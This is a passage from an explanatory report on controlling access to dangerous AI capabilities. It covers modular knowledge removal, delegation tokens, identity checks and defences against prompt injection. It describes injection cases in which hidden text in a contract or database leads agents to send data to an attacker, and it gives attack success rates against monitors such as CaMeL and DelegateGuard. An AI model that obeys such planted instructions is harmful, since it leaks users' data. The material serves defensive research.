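The main test used models with 800 million parameters (weights). They trained on about 16 billion tokens of ordinary web pages, code and general scientific papers. Including the general papers kept a module from getting credit for merely learning how scientific papers look. The four restricted subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language, which stood in for a company's private code. Each subject added only about 40 million tokens.

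The standard for comparison was data filtering, which leaves restricted text out of the training data. It requires a provider to train a separate model for each combination of permissions. The researchers also tested two methods that need less computation. One trains a filtered model and then adds a removable "LoRA adapter", a small set of extra weights, for each subject. The other, MaxEnt, trains a model on all the data and then tries to remove what it learned from the restricted text.

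Roland and colleagues give these average compute ratios:

| Method | Ordinary text | Permitted subjects | Removed subjects | Removed subjects after finetuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| MaxEnt | 0.89 | 1.01 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Switching off a GRAM module worked almost as well as never training on the subject, and GRAM needed one training run, while filtering the training data needed five. MaxEnt seemed to remove the most until the researchers finetuned each model on about half a million tokens of restricted text. The finetuning restored most of what MaxEnt had seemed to remove, much as a few examples had undone the password locks.

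The adapters did slightly better than GRAM on both measures of removal. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once, as they would be for a user with several permissions. Turning on all four modules instead of virology alone lowered the virology ratio from 0.99 to 0.95 with GRAM, and from 0.95 to 0.78 with adapters. GRAM's four modules therefore give 16 usable combinations from a single training run.

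### Knowledge that overlaps

The average ratio of 0.54 is far from 0, and the ratio varied widely between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM's ratio was 0.07 for Lisp, 0.65 for nuclear physics and 0.76 for cybersecurity. The 0.76 means that the model without its cybersecurity module still predicted security papers as well as the ordinary model had after three-quarters of its training.

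The likely reason is that ordinary text teaches much of the same material. Few other texts resemble Lisp code, but security papers use ideas that also appear in general programming and computer science. Even filtering out the security papers would leave those ideas in the training data. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

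This is a serious problem for exploits, because debugging and attacking both depend on recognising flaws. Moving that skill into a restricted module would make the public model worse at debugging, but leaving it in the core would let attackers use it. The method seems better suited to specialised knowledge that few people need, such as how to modify a particular virus. Even for that kind of knowledge, the experiments measured only how well models predict papers, and a model that predicts virology papers poorly might still help with some laboratory work.

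The modules also separate subjects, not purposes, so the penetration tester's cybersecurity module would still be on when she asked for the wiping program.

### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology on and turning the other three subjects off. GRAM's ratio for the removed subjects fell from 0.70 in the smallest model to 0.42 in the largest, the same as with filtering at that size. Finetuning fully restored the removed abilities in the smallest GRAM model, but raised the ratio to only 0.45 in the largest.

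This suggests that removal gets more effective as models grow, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. The finetuning result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers finetuned every size of model on the same half a million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. These tokens equalled more than a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. A determined attacker with a large model would probably use more.

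The compute ratio also compares each model with an ordinary one of the same size. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A provider trying to prevent a biological attack needs to know whether the model could give useful help, and larger models could be more likely to give it even as the ratio falls.

### Labelling the training data

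With GRAM, the provider has to label the training text, but nobody has to label answers when users ask for them. Labeling the text was easy in the experiments because the label came from the source: papers from a virology collection trained the virology module. A provider would also have to find the virology in web pages, textbooks and forum posts that cover many subjects.

Labelling data before training has some advantages over labelling answers as the model writes them. The provider has time to consult experts about difficult cases, and an attacker can't keep rewording a request until the labelling fails. But mistakes are harder to correct. If a classifier misses a dangerous answer, the user gets that one answer, and the provider can retrain the classifier. If the provider misses a set of virology papers, the core may learn from them, and every user then gets some of that knowledge. Fixing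 this could require retraining the model.

GRAM tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. The researchers removed the labels from half of the data and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and the adapter method treated unlabelled text as ordinary text, and both had a ratio of 0.85 for the removed subjects. GRAM let every module help predict unlabelled text and learn from it, and its ratio was 0.60. The researchers think a module that has already specialised in virology absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology text.

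Real mistakes might not be spread so evenly. A labelling system could miss every paper on animal viruses, for example, and the virology module might then never learn to recognise them as virology. Roland and colleagues list such errors as a subject for future research.

The provider also has to choose its categories before training. A module for all of virology would give the vaccine researcher far more than she needs, but a narrower one requires experts to divide the training data more finely. If the provider discovers a new danger after training, it will have no module for that danger to switch off.

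### Dials instead of switches

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, adapt an existing model instead of training one from scratch. (Their title uses "capability" in the AI sense.) Their method needs no labels on the original training data, which makes it much cheaper to apply. They used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and the whole process took about 45 hours on single graphics processors.

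The method rewrites 84 of the model's large tables of weights so that each becomes an ordered series of components. Each table has a setting with ten levels, which controls how many of those components the model uses. The model is first trained to keep working when some tables use fewer components. A search then looks for combinations of settings that reduce the model's accuracy on a hazardous subject without affecting anything else. There are 10⁸⁴ possible combinations, so the search can try only a tiny fraction.

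The settings form what mathematicians call a lattice. One setting is below another if none of its dials is higher. Any two settings have a "meet", which takes the lower level on each dial, and a "join", which takes the higher. An invented example with three dials shows how this works:

| Setting | Dial 1 | Dial 2 | Dial 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricts biology | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| Restricts chemistry | 10 | 6 | 10 |
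| Meet of the two | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Join of the two | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If the provider bars a user from both biology and chemistry, that user gets the meet, which is the model with both restrictions. The join applies to users who work together. If one user is barred only from biology and another only from chemistry, they can pass questions to each other and share the answers. Vanagas and colleagues therefore treat the pair as having access to the join, which here is the unrestricted model.

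In this case the provider had trusted one of the pair with each subject. The danger is greater when the provider bars both users from biology but uses different settings for each. If one has the first dial turned down and the other has the second, their join is again the unrestricted model. The paper therefore requires that a subject stay restricted at the join whenever the provider has barred every member of the group from it. A provider could meet this requirement by starting from the same biology setting for everyone it bars from biology, so that their join still has those dials turned down.

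The join may overstate what two colluding users can do, since neither ever runs the model at that setting. The paper proves only that, on each subject, the two together can do at least as well as the better of them. No choice of settings helps if one user has permission for biology and passes the answers on.

### How well the dials worked

The search tries many settings, so the best score may partly reflect luck on the questions used for testing. To allow for this, the researchers split each set of test questions in half before they began. They used one half for the search and looked at the other half only once, at the end. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

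| Restricted subject | Drop in accuracy, search half | Drop in accuracy, held-out half | Accuracy left, held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 7.5 points | 3.8 points | 61% |
| Chemistry | 16.0 points | 5.3 points | 43% |
| Cybersecurity | 3.4 points | −1.0 points | 43% |

The restrictions were too weak to use for access control. With biology restricted, the model still answered 61% of the hazardous biology questions correctly, compared with 65% without the restriction. Restricting cybersecurity slightly raised the model's cybersecurity score, and the researchers found no cybersecurity setting that kept damage to the model's general command of language within their limit.

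Combining restrictions largely preserved their effects. With both the biology and chemistry settings active, accuracy fell by 6.8 points on biology and 6.9 on chemistry, more than either setting achieved alone. No combination the researchers tested on held-out questions reversed more than 2.4 points of an earlier reduction.

However, combining settings did more damage to the model's other abilities. Biology and chemistry together lowered scores on unrelated subjects, such as history and law, by 6 points. With a second model, SmolLM2-1.7B, no single setting lowered scores on unrelated subjects by more than 1.6 points, but all three together lowered them by 17.1.

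The paper shows why a provider can't predict this damage by testing each restriction alone. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a history question 10 points above any wrong answer, and each restriction reduces that margin by 6. With either restriction alone, the margin is 4, so the model still answers correctly and a test finds no harm. With both, it is −2, and the model answers incorrectly. If every question were like this one, two restrictions that each look harmless would together make the model fail the whole test. A provider would therefore have to test every combination it planned to offer.

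Vanagas and colleagues also hoped that combining settings would show whether a restriction had removed knowledge or only hidden it. They report that this check failed. Their prediction held on the search half, with a correlation of 0.88, but not on the held-out half, where the correlation was −0.39.

### Models that anyone can download

Both methods rely on a server that the provider controls. Once a company publishes a model's weights, users can set the switches and dials themselves. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a design, called a tiered language model, intended to keep an ability locked even after the weights are published.

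The key is a secret list of swaps that rearranges about 5% of the model's weights, for example by exchanging a neuron in one layer with a neuron in another. The researchers first train the model to work in both arrangements. Then they teach the rearranged version the restricted ability, adjusting only the weights that the key moves and penalising any change in how the public version behaves. Anyone can download and run the public version, but only someone with the key can assemble the rearranged version.

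The researchers taught one model facts about 400 invented people. The model recalled every fact with the key and none without it. Applying a random 90% of the key recovered almost nothing. They also simulated an attacker who knew half of the biographies and finetuned the public version on them. The attack revealed none of the other half, whereas a similar attack often works on password-locked models.

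The biographies may have made that attack unusually hard, because facts about one invented person don't help anyone work out facts about another, whereas facts about viruses are more connected. The models were also small, at 180 and 650 million parameters, and the restricted abilities were harmless stand-ins such as speaking Spanish. El Feghali and colleagues offer no mathematical proof of security, and they found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves, though not where it moves them. The key for the larger model would fit in about 13 kilobytes, so it would be easy to send to a laboratory or to leak.

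With GRAM, a developer can instead delete the restricted modules before publishing an open model. This leaves no key to steal, although a laboratory that needed the full model would have to get it some other way. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a July 2026 newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, named deleting modules as one of the promising ways to make open models safer. Someone who downloads such a model could still try to teach it the missing subject. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power than they used could partly succeed, as with any filtered model.

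### What stands between GRAM and a working service

Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its Claude models and is not sure it ever will. The largest GRAM model had 5 billion parameters and learned only to predict text. Commercial models are much larger, and their developers then train them to follow instructions and hold conversations. Nobody knows yet whether that later training would let restricted abilities leak back into the core. The method would also complicate an already difficult training process.

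Users could also supply the missing knowledge themselves. In the comments on the announcement by Roland and colleagues, a reader asked whether GRAM would remain useful once models could work out anything they had not learned. Someone without permission might paste several virology textbooks into the prompt and let the model reason from them. Someone replied that this is still harder than asking a model that already knows virology, since the user has to find the material and pay for the model to process it. They added that the provider could monitor what users paste in and stop the model before it gives dangerous instructions, though this would again require software to read the text.

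## Delegation tokens and chains of delegation

A provider that could switch on a model's cybersecurity module for some requests would still have to decide which ones. People often act on permission that someone else gave them. Suppose a bank hires a testing firm to find out whether an attacker could get into its payroll server. The firm assigns a tester, the tester gives part of the job to an AI agent, and the agent starts a sub-agent. By the time the sub-agent requests an exploit from a language model, the bank's permission has been passed on four times.

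Security engineers call this sequence a delegation chain. At each step, the holder should be able to pass on a narrower permission than its own (attenuation) but never a wider one. Software usually carries the permission in a token, a piece of data sent with a request. These tokens are unrelated to the text tokens that models read.

### Macaroons

Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, describe a token whose holder can add limits without contacting the service that issued it, but cannot remove the limits already there. The design relies on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Anyone with the key can compute the code, but nobody can work back from the code to the key. The bank starts with a secret root key *K* and a public identifier for the token:

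*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier)

Whoever adds a limit uses the current signature as the key for the next one:

*s*ᵢ = HMAC(*s*ᵢ₋₁, limit *i*)

The token contains the identifier, the limits in readable form, and only the latest signature. The bank's chain could look like this:

| Step | Limit added | Signature passed on |
|---|---|---|
| **Bank to firm** | Payroll and web servers only, until December 18 | *s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, limit 1) |
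| **Firm to tester** | Only while the tester is logged in with the firm | *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, limit 2) |
| **Tester to agent** | Payroll server only, until 6 pm today | *s*₃ = HMAC(*s*₂, limit 3) |
| **Agent to sub-agent** | Login page only, for the next ten minutes | *s*₄ = HMAC(*s*₃, limit 4) |

The sub-agent receives all four limits and *s*₄. If it deletes the login-page limit, it needs *s*₃ to make the token valid again, and it can't calculate *s*₃ from *s*₄. Adding a limit that names another server doesn't help either, because the bank requires every limit to hold, so an extra one can only narrow the permission. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) studies the design formally, and Birgisson and colleagues report complete security proofs for three versions of it.

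When the sub-agent tries to reach the payroll server, the bank's gateway looks up *K*, recomputes the signatures from *s*₀ to *s*₄, and compares *s*₄ with the signature in the token. It then checks the request against each limit.

The bank can't see whether the tester is logged in at another company. For such cases, Birgisson and colleagues use a "third-party caveat". The firm creates a new secret key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the token, one that its login service can open and one that the bank can open. The login service checks that the tester is logged in and uses the key to sign a short-lived confirmation. The confirmation travels with the token, and the bank checks it with its own copy of the key. The bank and the login service never have to communicate directly.

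A limit is useful only if the gateway can check whether a request obeys it. The gateway can compare server names, page addresses and times, but to enforce a limit such as "look for flaws without exploiting them", it would have to distinguish a probe from an attack.

### OAuth token exchange

Many online services use OAuth to let users decide whether an app may access data such as their calendar. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program can trade one OAuth token for another. The program sends an authorisation server a token for the person it represents and, optionally, a second token for the party that will act on that person's behalf. The server decides whether to issue a new token and how much access it allows.

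The new token can use either "impersonation" or "delegation". An impersonation token names only the tester, so the service that receives it can't tell the agent from the tester. A delegation token names the tester as the person represented and the agent as the current actor. When the agent hands work to a sub-agent, the server can record the sub-agent as the current actor and keep the agent's name as history.

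Every step of this process goes through the server. If the bank runs that server, it can refuse or record a transfer, whereas with macaroons it learns about the sub-agent only when the sub-agent's request arrives. But *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, points out that only the server can narrow a token. An agent that starts dozens of short-lived sub-agents would have to contact the server for each one, and its developer may be tempted to give them all the same broad token.

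Under the standard, services must base their decisions on the current actor and treat earlier actors as information only. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a February 2026 note with no named author, adds that the earlier steps carry no signatures of their own, which makes the history weak evidence of who passed permission to whom.

### Identity tokens for agents

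Researchers have proposed extending OAuth, which predates AI agents, to cover them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro et al., 2025) uses three tokens. The first identifies the user, as in an ordinary login. The second identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations. The user signs the third, a delegation token, which refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and under what conditions, such as an expiry date. A service that receives the tokens can check whom the agent represents and what that person allowed.

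South and colleagues distinguish limits on resources, such as which folders an agent may open, from limits on tasks, such as drafting a financial report. Ordinary software can enforce resource limits reliably. Task limits are easier to express in plain language, but a model may misread them, or an attacker may manipulate it into ignoring them. They therefore recommend resource limits as the foundation, with written instructions as guidance. A model could translate a user's instructions into formal rules for the user to approve, although people may miss errors or approve rules without reading them.

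This advice suits the bank, which can list its servers, better than it suits a model provider, because "help with exploits" is a task.

South and colleagues suggest that when one agent instructs another, the second agent reply with a formal statement of how it interprets the limits. If a project agent asks an accounting agent for payment data, the accounting agent might answer that it will read only the totals and vendor names in one dataset. The user or the first agent can approve that interpretation before any work starts.

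Some of the 2026 standards work aims to name the parties consistently. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), a draft from April, observes that current systems represent agents inconsistently when they act for users across organisations. The draft has separate fields for the registered software, the person whose authority it uses, and the agent that is acting. It is an individual proposal, not an adopted standard. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) goes further and calls for cryptographic evidence that the authority at every step goes back to a human's grant. According to *AIP*, a Google DeepMind paper builds on macaroons to propose "Delegation Capability Tokens" that agents could pass to one another.

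With formats like these, a model provider could learn which tester is behind a sub-agent's request, but not whether the bank owns the payroll server.

### How the bank could prove its authority

Only the owner of a server can permit an attack on it. A model provider can let a security firm use its model to write exploits, but it can't authorise anyone to break into a bank's servers. The bank can authorise that, but it can't give the firm access to the provider's model. The firm therefore needs permission from both, and the provider can easily check only the permission it issued.

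The bank's macaroon doesn't solve this problem. Checking it requires the root key *K*, and anyone who has *K* can also create new tokens or remove the limits from existing ones, so the bank would be unwise to share it with a model provider. The provider could instead send the token to the bank to check. In *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for groups of agents, services similarly forward each macaroon to a central identity service. But the bank would then have to keep a checking service running, and it would learn whenever the tester asked the model for help.

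The bank could avoid this by signing with a private key. The provider would check the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create signatures. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes Biscuit tokens, which contain a series of signed blocks that the recipient can check offline. With a token of this kind, the provider could check each step of the chain:

1. **Bank to firm:** the signature matches the bank's public key, and the bank controls the named servers.
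2. **Firm to tester:** the firm has the provider's approval for exploit development, and the tester belongs to its approved team.
3. **Tester to agent:** the request comes through the tester's account, concerns the payroll server, and arrives before 6 pm.
4. **Agent to sub-agent:** the request concerns the login page, and the ten minutes have not run out.

The hardest part is verifying that the bank controls the servers. For a public website, the bank could publish its key in the records for its domain name, which only the domain's controller can edit. Companies that issue website certificates already use tests like this. But a payroll server usually sits on an internal network, where its address might be 10.0.0.5. Many other organisations use the same address internally, and no public record shows whose server it is. The provider would have to rely on the bank's statement, although a signed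 statement from an identified bank is much better evidence than the tester's word.

Ownership can also be divided. If the bank rents its servers from a cloud company, that company's rules may restrict testing. An employee who signs for the bank may also lack the authority to do so. Anthropic accepts an in-house red team's confirmation that each test has approval, rather than settling these questions itself.

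### Asking on someone else's behalf

A delegation chain shows only the transfers that people choose to record. The tester could send a friend's question under her own name and forward the answer, without passing on her token. The provider would see an ordinary request from a verified user. Birgisson and colleagues list this "proxying" of requests through an intermediary as one of the standard ways to share access to a service.

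Ordinary access control has the same weakness, because anyone who can read a file can copy it for others. But a copied file contains only what its author put there, while someone who can send a model questions through a verified user can ask follow-ups, report what went wrong and get advice about their own equipment. The tester could use a small program to forward messages from a public web page to her account.

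A narrow token limits what a tester's friend can do with tools, because the tester's agent can reach only the bank's payroll server. The token doesn't restrict where the model's answers go, so the tester could still request an exploit for that server and send it to the friend, who is targeting another company with the same software.

A provider could look for signs of relaying, such as an account that asks about unrelated systems at all hours, but it would probably miss an occasional question for a friend. Verification attaches the tester's name to each request, so she risks her own access by relaying questions for others. That should discourage casual favours more than deliberate collusion. A strict ban on delegation could also backfire, because colleagues who couldn't get their own tokens might send their questions through the tester, and the provider would no longer know who wanted the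 answers.

### Anthropic's limits on serving customers

A testing firm asks on other people's behalf as a business, and Anthropic has rules for this. The bank can't simply lend its own access to the firm, because Anthropic wants outside testing firms to apply for themselves. Once a firm has approval for its internal work, it must apply again for each service or product that it offers to customers, and a company officer has to sign off. The rules distinguish three kinds of offering:

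| | What customers can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **Managed service** | Receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed | Open to applications |
| **Constrained product** | Use a defensive tool without directing the model or seeing its raw output | Open for Defense Access, with data retention |
| **Unconstrained product** | Use any other kind of product, such as one that lets them prompt the model | Not yet available |

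The firm can therefore give the bank results, such as a report on its payroll server, but not the right to query Claude Mythos, for example through a chat window. A firm that serves customers without approval may lose its place in the programme.

Under the managed-service rule, someone at the firm must review the work before the customer sees it. This is a kind of content review, done by a person at the firm instead of the provider's software. A careful reviewer could notice that a customer wants something unrelated to the agreed test. But Anthropic has no obvious way to tell from the requests whether staff are reviewing the work or pasting in customers' questions and copying out the answers. Unlike a macaroon, which makes a forbidden request fail, these rules rely on the firm's honesty and its fear of losing access.

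A constrained product depends less on the staff, because the firm's software determines what customers can ask for.

### Hostile text and agents with tokens

An agent can also misuse its permission without anyone in the chain intending it. While examining the payroll server, the bank's agent might open a page where an attacker has written an instruction to copy the staff records to an outside address. This is called indirect prompt injection. If the agent obeys, it becomes a confused deputy, using the bank's permission for the attacker. *Delegation Without Trust* points out that the agent is authorized in such a case even though the use is not intended.

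Attenuation limits the damage. In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) built a monitor that runs outside the model and checks each agent's actions against a grant. The grant specifies the purpose of the work, the kinds of data the agent may handle, the operations it may perform, where it may send data, and how many more times it may delegate. A sub-agent's grant must stay within its parent's in every respect and allow fewer further delegations.

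In one example, a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and an agent delegates the formatting. The contract contains a hidden instruction to send its terms to an outside address first. The monitor blocks the transfer because the formatting agent is allowed to send data only to the user.

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested two small open models on 45 such attacks. One model attempted the attacker's action 42 times and the other 44 times, and the monitor blocked every attempt. Any correctly built monitor would have done the same, because each attack broke a rule in the grant. The experiment does show that the models' own resistance offered little protection. The monitor's effectiveness also depends on who writes the grants. When the researchers added one outside address to the grants for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks got past the monitor.

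*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that limiting an agent's authority addresses only part of the problem if hostile text can still influence how the agent uses it. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, from 2025, tries to prevent that influence. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works:

1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but no untrusted text, and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
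2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and operates the tools.
3. When a step involves untrusted text, a "quarantined" model with no tools extracts the information that the program needs.
4. The interpreter tags each piece of information with its source and permitted readers, and checks the tags before using a tool. CaMeL calls these tags "capabilities", although they describe data and don't grant access to anything.

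Suppose a user asks an agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him the time of a meeting. A hostile message in the channel can't add a step that deletes files, because the program already exists when the message is read. The message might still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. A rule against sending messages to addresses from untrusted sources would prevent that, but it would also block the legitimate task unless the user confirmed the address.

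*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives CaMeL's results on AgentDojo, a standard set of tasks and attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It also needed nearly three times as much text from the models.

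*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports an exception in runs without tag checks. When a user asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program that could carry out whatever the file said, so the user had in effect given control to whoever wrote the file.

Nikolaou and colleagues extend CaMeL by checking the program before it runs. One of their rules requires an agent to get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. Their software examines the possible paths through the program and sends any path that breaks the rule back to the privileged model to repair. The bank could use a similar rule to reject any plan that contacts a server before confirming that the test covers it.

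### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, and its protection can fail when agents delegate. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) set up a coordinator, a database agent and a messaging agent, each with its own CaMeL. They asked the coordinator to send a summary of some job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

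The database agent and the coordinator treated the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the coordinator as its user, so it trusted the whole message, including the planted instruction, and emailed the details to the attacker. The bank's chain has the same weakness whenever the agent summarises something from the payroll server for its sub-agent.

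Peters-Gill and colleagues fix this by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels, so that the model planning the sub-agent's work never sees the data. On their benchmark for groups of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with a separate CaMeL for each agent, and 0.0% with the new design. The flaw made little difference on that benchmark, although an attacker who knew about it could target it. The new design completed fewer tasks, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

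*Authority Is Not a String* (2026) deals with permissions in a team of programming agents. If the whole team shares one policy, an agent that only needs to run tests can also change code, because another agent needs that permission. The paper's system gives each agent its own permissions, much as the bank's chain does.

Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a security company, warn that researchers have mostly tested such defences against fixed sets of attacks. Earlier defences that relied on recognising hostile text also did well on fixed tests, but attackers who knew how they worked then broke most of a group of twelve more than 90% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues' tailored attack on Progent, which checks each tool use against a policy, succeeded 2.6% of the time. A standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time against Progent and 25.8% of the time with no defence. These results are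 encouraging, but they come from one small model and one style of attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45% to 27%.

### Why these defences protect actions more than knowledge

All of these systems apply their checks when an agent uses a tool or sends data. Narisetty and colleagues note that such checks do not prevent harm that lies in the text itself, as when a poisoned document leads to a misleading summary. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes such cases from its goals.

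Tran-Truong and colleagues prove a related limit. A monitor that ignores the content and length of messages can't distinguish a harmless message from one that contains a secret. If it lets an agent post harmless messages where an attacker can read them, it must also let the agent post the secret there. The researchers tried 26 attacks, most of which stayed within the agents' permissions. DelegateGuard let three leak data, all in a code-review task where the agent could post public comments. A monitor that searched the text for the secret stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate tasks.

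The proof is about leaked data, but the same reasoning applies to information stored in a model. A model's reply goes to the user, who is allowed to receive it and can read it. A check that ignores the text will give the same result whether the reply contains textbook immunology or a way for a virus to escape the immune system.

The bank's gateway has the same limit, since it controls the agent's connections but not what the model tells the tester. CaMeL wouldn't help either. It guards against text from other people, which is reasonable when the danger comes from a stranger's email, but it trusts the user's request and so offers no protection when the user is the attacker.

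## Spoofing: false, stolen and borrowed authority

A signed chain of permission from the bank to the sub-agent is useful only if the model provider is right about who the people in it are. An attacker could pose as a tester with a forged passport, steal a real tester's login, or pay her to share it. All of these count as "spoofing", but they defeat different checks:

| What the attacker uses | Example | Check that fails |
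|---|---|---|
| **Forged identity evidence** | An altered driving licence | Identity proofing, which ties an account to a real person |
| **A true identity with false claims about work** | A real person who invents a security job | The review of who qualifies |
| **Stolen credentials** | A copied password or API key | Authentication |
| **A sold or lent account** | A verified tester who rents out her login | None, because the provider assumes that the person it verified is the one typing |
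| **Many accounts run by one actor** | A company with thousands of accounts | Limits and bans that apply to single accounts |

Improving one check may do nothing for the others. A better passport scanner won't catch a real tester who rents out her login.

### Forged documents and faces

Online identity checks usually ask for a photo of an identity document and a selfie. Software then checks whether the document is genuine and whether the faces match. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that also writes sign-in standards, defines two error rates for the document check in its *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026). The false accept rate is the share of attempts with a fraudulent document that the software confirms as genuine, and the false reject rate is the share of honest attempts with a genuine document that it rejects.

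In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security tested seven commercial document checkers on identity documents from Maryland and California, and on fakes that a government laboratory helped supply. According to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, five accepted too many fakes to meet the department's minimum standard, and four rejected too many genuine documents. One checker accepted 13.8% of the fakes and rejected 0.6% of the genuine documents. Another rejected more than 97% of the genuine documents but accepted over 10% of the fakes.

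Software that matches selfies to documents did better. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* says 10 of 16 systems met all the minimum standards. The department anonymised the document checkers, so its results don't show how well Persona, which checks IDs for both OpenAI and Anthropic, would have done.

Companies that sell identity checks also publish figures on the fraud they catch. Veriff's *Identity Fraud Report 2027* classifies 3.7% of verification attempts in 2026 as potentially fraudulent. Entrust's *The Professionalization of Fraud* gives a document fraud rate of 2.5% for the year to August 2026, the lowest in the report's eight-year history. But it reports that moderately sophisticated fakes rose from about 2% to 39% of document fraud in a year. Such a sudden jump may partly reflect a change in how Entrust classifies cases.

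Entrust detected 165% more deepfakes (AI-generated faces or videos) than in the previous year. LexisNexis Risk Solutions found a 180% rise, but deepfakes were still involved in only 1% of failed checks (Lagonsin, 2026, *Deepfake fraud attacks rise 180% as identity checks fail*). Most of the document fraud that Entrust caught involved physical counterfeits.

An attacker can get a deepfake into an identity check through an injection attack, which replaces the camera's live picture with prepared images. The rate of these attacks rose 40% in Entrust's data. Some attackers inject genuine photos stolen from other people, so a provider has to check that the picture is coming live from a real camera as well as look for signs of AI generation.

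The companies' figures leave out any fraud they missed, because a deepfake that passed would be recorded as a genuine customer. The government test is better evidence of how often checks fail, since the testers knew which documents were fake.

### True names and invented jobs

Someone with a genuine passport can still lie about their work. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) lists educational accounts, security research programmes and startup organisations as the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. All three depend on what applicants say they do. *Free tokens for sale*, a report by Okta, which sells sign-in software, describes a reseller that claimed to offer cheap access to Claude by using credits meant for startups.

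These cases show that people abuse claims about work, though mostly to get cheap access or avoid regional restrictions. Anthropic doesn't say how many of the fraudulent accounts used a real person's name.

The provider can confirm evidence with whoever issued it, as Anthropic prefers to do. Anthropic also tells applicants that the name on their evidence must match the person or organisation it is verifying, which makes it harder to borrow a stranger's certificate. Defense Access doesn't require such evidence of work, so someone who applies under their real identity but invents a job could have a good chance of approval.

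### How a hardware key protects an account

A verified account can also attract thieves. Entrust found that takeovers of existing accounts made up 52% of fraud in banking, slightly more than fraud with new accounts. It also cites a Verizon report that found 39% of data breaches involved stolen credentials. The people who got into Mythos Preview reportedly used a contractor's credentials.

Passwords are easy to steal because the user has to reveal them to sign in. A fake sign-in page can collect a password and the code from a text message, then pass both to the real site. A hardware security key avoids this by never revealing its secret:

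1. When the user registers the device, it creates a private key, which stays inside it, and a public key, which goes to the provider.
2. The device also sends a signed statement identifying its model. This is called attestation, and the manufacturer's signature lets the provider confirm that the statement is genuine.
3. At each sign-in, the provider sends a new random number. The device signs it, together with information that identifies the website.
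4. The provider checks the signature with the public key.

A fake page has a different address, so it can't get a signature that works on the real site. An old signature doesn't work either, because the random number changes with each sign-in. Security engineers call this kind of sign-in "phishing-resistant".

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, OpenAI checks an individual's ID to decide whether to give them Daybreak, and the hardware key then protects the account at later sign-ins. Existing individual users had until October 1, 2026, to register one. OpenAI uses attestation to confirm the hardware key's model, and the private key must be impossible to copy off the device. A passkey (a similar sign-in key) stored on a phone or in a password manager does not meet this requirement. But the account needs two sign-in methods, and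 the second can be another passkey, so a user who registers a hardware key may not always sign in with it.

An attacker who can't sign in may instead pose as an owner who has lost the key. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Account Security*, the setting that individual Daybreak users must turn on disables account recovery by email and text message. Support staff can't restore access, so deceiving them won't help an attacker. Users can recover an account with a saved recovery key after a 48-hour wait. The drawback is that an honest user who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

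OpenAI handles organisations through a separate process, so these rules don't cover all Daybreak users. Anthropic already requires phishing-resistant sign-in for organisations in its upper two tiers and will extend the requirement to Defense Access on December 15, 2026.

Even when sign-in is secure, an attacker can get into an account by stealing its session token, which the browser stores so that the user doesn't have to sign in again for every message. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) warns that attackers often steal these tokens from the user's machine. Advanced Account Security shortens sessions, so a stolen token works for less time.

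### Tokens that need a key

A session token is usually a bearer token, meaning that it works for whoever holds it. So is an ordinary API key.

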